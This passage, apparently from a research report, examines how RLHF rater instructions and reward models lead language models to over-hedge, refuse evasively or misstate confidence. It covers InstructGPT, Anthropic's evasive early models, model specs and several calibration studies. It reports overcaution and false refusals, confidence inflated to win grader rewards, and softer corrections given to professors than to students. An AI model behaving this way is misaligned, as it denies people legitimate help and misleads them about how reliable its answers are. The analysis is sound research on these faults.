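Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the grader catches every error, the model learns to state 60% confidence. If the grader catches only half the errors, the model learns to state 80%, because the other half are marked correct. If the grader caught only one error in eleven, as Hosking's crowdworkers did with assertive answers, the model would learn to state 96% and would be rewarded as if it were perfectly calibrated.

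## Developers' reports of models that hedge too much

Preference training can also make a model too cautious. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported this fault in models they had trained with RLHF. OpenAI's model hedged on simple questions, while Anthropic's models avoided sensitive ones. Both companies linked the fault to the instructions they gave raters.

### The cannonball and the pumpkin

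Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model answered that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result, because it depended on factors such as the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. It then listed several likely outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it. The researchers comment that the pumpkin would probably explode. They give the reply as an example of a more general fault, in which the model answers a simple question by saying there is no single answer and listing several, even when one is fairly clear.

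The reply opens by expressing strong doubt, then gives a list so broad that almost any result would fit it. A rater might find the reply tiresome but would struggle to mark it wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they told raters to "reward epistemic humility", meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have favored hedged answers in general, and the reward model may have learned the same preference. This fits the rater model, in which raters who follow a rule favoring humility reward hedging even on a question this easy.

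This explanation is a conjecture. The researchers chose the prompt because it showed the fault, although they did not select among the model's outputs. They do not report how often the fault occurred, and they could not have counted it from the rating form, which had boxes for made-up facts, opinions and moral judgments but none for needless hedging.

The paper also compares the reply with one from GPT-3, which wrote that pumpkins are strong magnets, and not with one from the supervised model that RLHF started from. The model could therefore have learned to hedge before RLHF began.

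If raters did favor hedging, a preference too small for anyone to notice in the ratings could have had a visible effect. OpenAI used a drift penalty of β = 0.02, lower than any value in the earlier calculations. If hedged answers win 51% of comparisons, the reward gap is ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of hedging by e^(0.04/0.02) ≈ 7.4, so a model that hedged on 20% of questions ends up hedging on 65%. Real training may stop well short of the optimum.

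### Doubt and invention in one reply

Another of the paper's examples contains both hedging and overconfidence. InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Its response was that there was "no clear answer" but many theories. It included the claim that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It ended with a statement that there is no hard scientific evidence and that the decision is up to each individual.

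OpenAI presents this as a failure to notice a false premise. The model hedges about which theory is right but states without qualification that experts hold such theories. A researcher counting epistemic markers could easily classify the reply as cautious.

On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The researchers also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, and told them to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain. The RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and GPT-3 was worse at this. Some of the added caution may therefore have been useful, although neither result shows whether the model's ordinary hedges appeared on the questions it was likely to get wrong.

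### What OpenAI told its raters

The paper's appendix includes part of the instructions for the final evaluations. This excerpt doesn't mention epistemic humility. It tells raters to favor clear language and answers that aren't long or rambling. It also warns against hedging about a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear." By these standards, the replies about the pumpkin and the socks should both lose marks.

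Raters worked under different instructions when they produced the training data, and OpenAI revised its guidance during the project, so readers can't tell from the printed instructions how OpenAI worded the rule about humility. A rule to prefer answers that admit uncertainty would reward a hedge on any question, whereas a rule to prefer answers whose confidence matches the evidence would count against the cannonball reply. Raters could also have misapplied a well-worded rule, because spotting a hedge is easier than judging whether it is justified.

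Under the final instructions, raters could usually prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes areas such as therapy, loan applications, and medical or legal advice. A model trained with a similar rule could become more cautious on those subjects even if it was no more likely to be wrong about them.

### Evasive answers learned from safety data

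Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated responses to every remotely sensitive question, which greatly limited their usefulness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper, describes the models from that work as often evasive, with canned replies such as "I can't answer that", and says that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

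Such replies are weak evidence that a model is uncertain about facts. A model could decline to discuss a poison even if it would almost always describe the poison's effects correctly. Training a model to recognize what it doesn't know would not stop it from giving these replies.

Anthropic's way of collecting harmlessness data helps explain the excessive hedging. Crowdworkers chose the *more* harmful of two answers, and training treated the other as better. A canned refusal is rarely the more harmful answer, so it can do as well as a careful reply that explains the danger and suggests something safer. It may even do better, since a longer reply gives a rater more to object to. Such data show a model what to avoid, but not what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.

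Anthropic found that the trained model's answers to harmful requests scored near the top of the range the reward model gave to answers in the human comparisons. The researchers expected such a model to be hard to provoke into harmful answers but not very helpful.

They partly solved the problem by including more prompts from ordinary, helpful conversations in the RLHF stage. A made-up example shows why this could work. Suppose an evasive answer beats a substantive one in 70% of comparisons on harmful requests but only 35% on ordinary ones. By the Bradley–Terry formula, evading earns 0.85 more reward on harmful requests and 0.62 less on ordinary ones. A model that treats both kinds of request alike responds to the average:

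| Harmful requests among the training prompts | Average gain from evading |
|---|---|
| 50% | +0.11 |
| 42% | about 0 |
| 25% | −0.25 |

Adding ordinary prompts reverses the incentive to evade, but it doesn't teach the model to tell a harmful request from a merely sensitive one. In this example, the model would also stop evading requests it should decline. Anthropic hoped to address this by having crowdworkers choose the best possible answer, so that models could learn what the paper calls "hostage negotiation" instead of just ending the conversation.

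Llama 2's failure to give a recipe for sloe gin, described earlier, is similar. Researchers call this a false refusal, which is when a model declines a harmless request on safety grounds. We can't tell from one such reply which part of Meta's training was responsible.

### When Anthropic changed the instructions

Anthropic later gave its raters a different instruction, and the results changed. For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, crowdworkers compared answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Anthropic told them to choose the more nuanced and transparent answer over the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are based on wins and losses.

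In the earlier paper, a model trained to be both helpful and harmless had scored far higher on harmlessness than one trained only to be helpful. The gap was much smaller under the new instruction, and Anthropic believes this is because raters now penalized evasiveness. The helpful and harmless model's harmlessness score fell in the later stages of its training, and Anthropic suspects that it was growing more evasive. If so, its training was still rewarding replies that raters now disliked.

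This is the best evidence in these reports that instructions can change how raters treat cautious answers. But Anthropic compared scores from two papers rather than having raters judge the same answers under both instructions, so other differences between the tests may have contributed.

The same paper introduced a training method that used an AI judge instead of people to assess harmlessness. According to Anthropic, the resulting model was "virtually never evasive" and often gave nuanced, harmless replies. Reinforcement learning for harmlessness therefore doesn't have to produce evasive models. However, the paper's description of the replies is a general observation, and the AI judge also applied a different standard than the people had.

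### What developers ask for now

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long documents about how their models should behave, which are similar in some ways to rater instructions. When OpenAI first released its *Model Spec* (2024), it said it intended researchers and data labelers to use the document as a guide when creating RLHF data. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, but had based parts of it on earlier RLHF guidelines. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the document directly.

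In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) asks for a concise disclaimer on sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and money. The disclaimer should say that the model is not a professional, recommend seeing one where appropriate, or do both. (OpenAI revised the document again that December, in an update described in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).)

The examples rule out both overconfident and overly cautious replies. In one, a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. Replying "You have orthostatic hypotension" counts as a violation. The approved reply names the same condition as the typical cause, lists what can bring it on, and says when to see a doctor. In another, a user asks whether to buy shares in Acme. A reply that only explains why the model can't give specific investment advice is also a violation. The approved reply also declines to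 give direct advice, but it adds that broad index funds suit most people's goals better than individual shares, and offers to set out the case for and against Acme.

The diagnosis lacks a disclaimer and is also overconfident, since one sentence from a user can't establish a medical condition. But the general rule requires disclaimers based on the subject, not the chance of error. A rater who followed it closely would mark down a medical answer without a disclaimer even if the answer was 99% likely to be right. If such a rule guides training, disclaimers on medical answers are partly a design choice.

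Anthropic puts more emphasis on the harm that caution can do. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, reject help that is given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". The document, published in January 2026, plays a part in training Anthropic's Claude models. It covers all the kinds of hedging distinguished at the start:

| Kind | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
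| Weakener | Acknowledge uncertainty when relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
| Vagueness | Don't give deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people |
| Neutrality on a contested value | Discuss the arguments on topics such as abortion, but by default don't share a personal opinion |
| Cautionary disclaimer | Leave out warnings and caveats that aren't necessary or useful |
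| Refusal | Don't refuse reasonable requests because of very unlikely harms, and be open about not helping |

Anthropic calls deliberate vagueness "epistemic cowardice" and treats it as a breach of honesty. It also asks for reticence on divisive political topics, which some users will experience as the same thing. Reticence differs because the model openly withholds its opinion instead of giving an answer that only looks like one.

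Anthropic also suspects that training a model on a narrow rule about caution can change how it behaves in other situations. For example, a model might be trained always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this isn't in the user's interest. The company worries that the model might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs more generally. That would resemble the earlier calculation, in which a reward for hedging on hard questions also led to hedging on easy ones. Anthropic presents this as a risk and doesn't report an experiment on this rule.

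Neither document shows how the models behave. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It focused on cases where one of a company's models judged whether another had followed the company's guidelines, and still found "significant and consistent discrepancies". This overall result doesn't measure hedging in particular. Anthropic warns that its models may not always match its stated ideals.

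### Do instructions explain the conflict with the audits?

These reports seem to conflict with the audits of public preference data, in which hedged or deflecting answers tended to lose. For Anthropic's models, averaging may explain much of the conflict. Both audits included the company's "Helpful and Harmless" dialogues, where Movva and colleagues found a 14-point penalty for expressing uncertainty or deflecting.

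In the made-up example above, evasive answers won 70% of comparisons on harmful requests and 35% on ordinary ones. If a quarter of the pairs concern harmful requests, evasive answers win 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 44% overall. An audit of all the pairs would show a penalty of about 12 points for evading, close to the one Movva and colleagues found. A model trained on the same data could still learn to evade harmful requests, and perhaps also questions that resemble them. Movva and colleagues also found that raters penalized answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests, which is consistent with this.

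Different instructions to raters could explain the InstructGPT case. The OpenAI data that Zhou and colleagues audited came from separate projects on web-based answers and summaries, whose raters may have had no rule about humility. But neither audit covered the InstructGPT rankings, so nobody has shown that raters in that project preferred hedged answers. Instructions also don't explain everything, since people in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction but showed different preferences. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how instructions affect raters' data and the trained model's behavior.

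The developers' reports are good evidence that over-hedging occurs. The developers knew what they had told their raters, and they had little reason to invent faults in their own models. But the reports don't show how common over-hedging was. Researchers looking for an example could have found the cannonball reply whether the model over-hedged on one simple question in ten or one in a thousand.

The cause of hedging is harder to trace in current products. A warning at the end of a medical answer could come from raters who like warnings, from a written rule that an AI judge applies, or from a system prompt. A developer could test whether the system prompt is responsible by removing it and asking the same questions again. To separate the effect of the raters' preferences from that of the rule, the developer would have to collect new ratings without the rule and retrain the model on them.

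## How often deployed models hedge, and on which answers

In the most recent count, hedging was uncommon in finished models and only loosely related to error. On 30 and 31 May 2026, Sadi and colleagues put their 142 factual questions to Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They counted only unprompted hedges.

Each question came in two versions. One asked, for example, which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the other left out his name and asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters coded the wording of the answers, counting phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges:

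| Questions | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Missing a key detail | 27.3% | 16.4% |
| Both versions together | 24.7% | 11.1% |

Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one. A hedge from these models is therefore a useful warning, but answers without one are still often wrong.

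The AUROC for this signal was 0.56, barely above chance. It is calculated from random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, with ties counted as half, and ties are common because most answers have no hedge. If we count only whether an answer has a hedge, 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right answers have one. Only the wrong answer is hedged in 0.247 × 0.889 ≈ 22% of pairs, and only the right answer is hedged in 0.111 × 0.753 ≈ 8%. The other 70% are ties, and half of them count, so the total is 22 + 35 = 57%, close to the reported figure. Hedges would have to be much more common on wrong answers, or much rarer on right ones, to raise the AUROC far above chance.

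The result also depends on how the raters treated clarification requests. At first, both raters marked many replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues recoded 247 clarification requests and refusals as abstentions before the analysis. Otherwise, many of these replies would probably have counted as hedged errors, and the models' hedging would have looked better targeted than it was.

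*MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of knowledge about MRI physics and scanners, found an even weaker relationship between hedging and errors. Across 5,460 free-text answers from four models, hedging predicted errors no better than chance, with a score of about 0.50 for every model. A model that almost never hedged or nearly always hedged would also score about 0.50, so the score doesn't show whether these models hedged too little or too much.

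### How rarely models decline

Abstention was rarer still. The five models in Sadi's study answered 59.9% of clear questions correctly and 38.5% incorrectly, and abstained on 1.7%. Nine of the 12 abstentions were on questions that referred to answer options missing from the prompt. On the remaining 640 clear prompts, the models abstained only three times, although about a third of their answers were wrong. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that benchmarks reward guessing.

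The models abstained much more often when a key detail was missing. They asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of those prompts, and the rate was similar for all five models. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They mentioned the missing context or named the person or thing they assumed the question was about in only 27 of 471 answers. The models may have abstained more on these prompts because a missing name, unlike a gap in their own knowledge, is visible in the question's wording.

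These rates may be low partly because the researchers asked for concise answers and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest level. They also tested no proprietary models.

### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for numerical confidence instead of counting hedges. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, they stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

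This average combines opposite errors. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, which the models answered well, all but the smallest were underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

The tests also differed in subject and format, so the researchers built one in which they could vary the difficulty alone. In LifeEval, a model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within a given number of years. US life tables supply the true chance:

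| Guess must be within | Average stated confidence | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The true chance rises by 82 points from the first row to the second, but stated confidence rises by only 46. This narrow range of confidence could by itself produce complaints about both hedging and overconfidence, even if the model had no general tendency toward either. If these confidence levels were put into words, "probably" might accompany a guess that is right 92% of the time, and a user would find the doubt unnecessary. "There's a reasonable chance" might accompany a guess that is wrong nine times in ten, and a user who relied on it would call the model overconfident.

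Michael and colleagues measured how narrow that range was by calculating the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. The slope is about 0 if confidence falls in step with the true chance, and about 1 if confidence doesn't change. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was about as high on the hardest questions as on the easiest. The six chat models averaged 0.732, while the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.168. The pattern could be weaker in newer reasoning models, although some models may have seen the life tables in training.

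Models' confidence scores may also behave differently from their hedged wording. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which models wrote "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. Their result is therefore direct evidence about stated confidence, and applying it to everyday hedging requires an inference.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private questions. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, though a single tester is a weak benchmark for people in general.

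### Hedging by models and by people

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that three models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Models can also differ from people in their wording.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, and the most successful human persuaders earned a bonus. Relative to the length of its messages, Claude used significantly fewer hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", than people did. It also used fewer words that strengthen a claim to a high degree, such as "deeply", but more that take it to the extreme, such as "completely".

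This comparison exaggerates how naturally confident Claude was, because the prompt told it to persuade and forbade disclaimers. On trivia questions, the prompt also gave Claude the right answer, and a person who knows the answer has little reason to hedge either. The messages were rather different too, since human persuaders wrote about 14 words per question and Claude wrote about 70.

Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Hedging didn't predict whether they followed a persuader, but extreme words such as "completely" did. Removing hedges may therefore affect persuasion less than adding strong claims, at least when the persuader is arguing for a particular answer.

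### Caution that follows the topic or the listener

Sadi and colleagues also asked the same five models 50 questions about safety, such as why people should never mix bleach and ammonia. When the user didn't say who they were, 90.8% of the answers included a safety caveat. Only about one in seven answers to clear factual questions had a hedge.

Any good answer about bleach and ammonia includes a warning, so the 90.8% doesn't mean that most of these caveats were unnecessary. Still, the models' caution clearly depended on the subject. Claiming expertise did not reliably reduce that caution. The rate was 94.4% for users who said they were physicians and 89.6% for those who said they were pharmacology researchers. It was 99.2% for patients who said they had just received a prescription, but that may itself be a reason for caution.

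On matters of opinion, the models showed caution by staying neutral. Raters judged 67.8% of their answers to clear opinion questions to be balanced, but only 27.0% when the researchers made the questions vaguer, possibly because vague questions give fewer signs that people disagree about them.

Models also soften corrections of settled facts. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5, requests that contained a false claim, for example from a student who wanted study resources on it or a professor who wanted academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of replies, but they typically called the claim false outright in fewer than half of those. In others, they used softer phrases, such as "an oversimplification".

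Lack of knowledge is not the main reason the models fail to push back on false claims, because most of them pushed back more often when the user asked whether the statement was true. They were also more direct with students than with professors. The models may soften a correction without doubting it, as people do to be polite to a superior. But the study's category for indirect pushback also includes suggesting a better alternative, so it covers more than hedging. In an experiment with 300 people, readers could see indirect pushback as neutral or as agreeing with the false claim.

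### Language and risk

Hedging also differs between languages. Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same multiple-choice questions in five languages and had native speakers judge how certain its phrases sounded. Weak markers such as "I think" appeared in about 4% of its English answers and 59% of its Japanese answers. Strong markers appeared in 42% of English answers, 53% of German and 80% of Mandarin.

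The prompts told the model to include a marker and gave five examples each of certainty and uncertainty, so these rates don't show how often it uses markers unprompted. Differences in accuracy can't explain the large differences between languages. GPT-4o was right 81% of the time in English, 77% in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin, and it used the most strong markers in the language where it was least accurate. The pattern more closely matches how speakers of each language tend to express themselves. *Pushback in a Haystack* found a similar effect in newer models, whose corrections in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba were mostly indirect.

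A model may choose the wrong words for a risk even when it receives all the information about it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions in contexts ranging from cancer to restaurant recommendations. They asked each model to pick one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was, each from a list of seven. The likelihood phrases ranged from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

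The nine models usually picked the same phrase for a repeated prediction, but the order of their phrases often didn't match the order of the numbers. They did worse on certainty than on likelihood. Giving them the summary figures made them less sensitive to context but didn't fix the mismatch between phrases and numbers. Most of the models were small, though GPT-5.4 was among them.

In a 2025 experiment by Jackson and colleagues, cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, models were less likely to explain a probability in words when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Users may need an explanation most in those cases.

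### A moderate rate can hide both faults

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 to easy questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and 40 to hard ones, which it gets right 40% of the time. Many of the easy questions are about health, so it hedges on a third of them. It hedges on only a quarter of the hard ones, most of which are about obscure facts. Within each group, its hedges have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. These invented numbers give:

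| Questions | Right, hedged | Right, plain | Wrong, hedged | Wrong, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 19 | 38 | 1 | 2 |
| 40 hard | 4 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| All 100 | 23 | 50 | 7 | 20 |

Most of the model's hedges are on answers it gets right. It hedges on 30 answers, 23 of them right, and gives 20 of its 27 wrong answers without a hedge. Its overall rate of hedging looks about right only because the totals of hedged and wrong answers are close. A user who mostly asks easy questions about health would complain about caveats, while one who asks 40 questions about obscure facts would get 30 answers without a hedge, and 18 of those 30 would be wrong.

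A hedge on a right answer can be reasonable, because the model can't predict which of its guesses will be right. If it hedged on every hard question and no easy one, 16 of its 40 hedges would still be on right answers. Its hedging rate would rise from 30% to 40%, but the number of unhedged wrong answers would fall from 20 to 3. A developer who responded to complaints by cutting hedges across the board would instead lower the hedging rate and leave more wrong answers unhedged.

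On factual questions, the models in Sadi's study were often overconfident but rarely too cautious. Per 100 answers to clear questions, they gave about 30 wrong answers without a hedge and only 5 right answers with one. Any excess caution was more likely in their safety caveats and balanced opinions, which a count of hedges on factual questions would miss.

### Why finished models can't reveal the cause

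Gemma 4 31B hedged on 39.2% of its wrong answers, and Gemma 3 27B on 19.1%. Comparing the finished models can't show whether the newer one hedged more because its raters rewarded doubt more, since the models also differ in size and may differ in other parts of their training.

The hard–easy pattern is also weak evidence about what raters prefer. Michael and colleagues suggest that RLHF may increase overconfidence if users prefer assured answers, but they didn't test this. Their main explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy as difficulty changes. Any noisy estimate of one's own accuracy can produce that pattern, with or without preference training.
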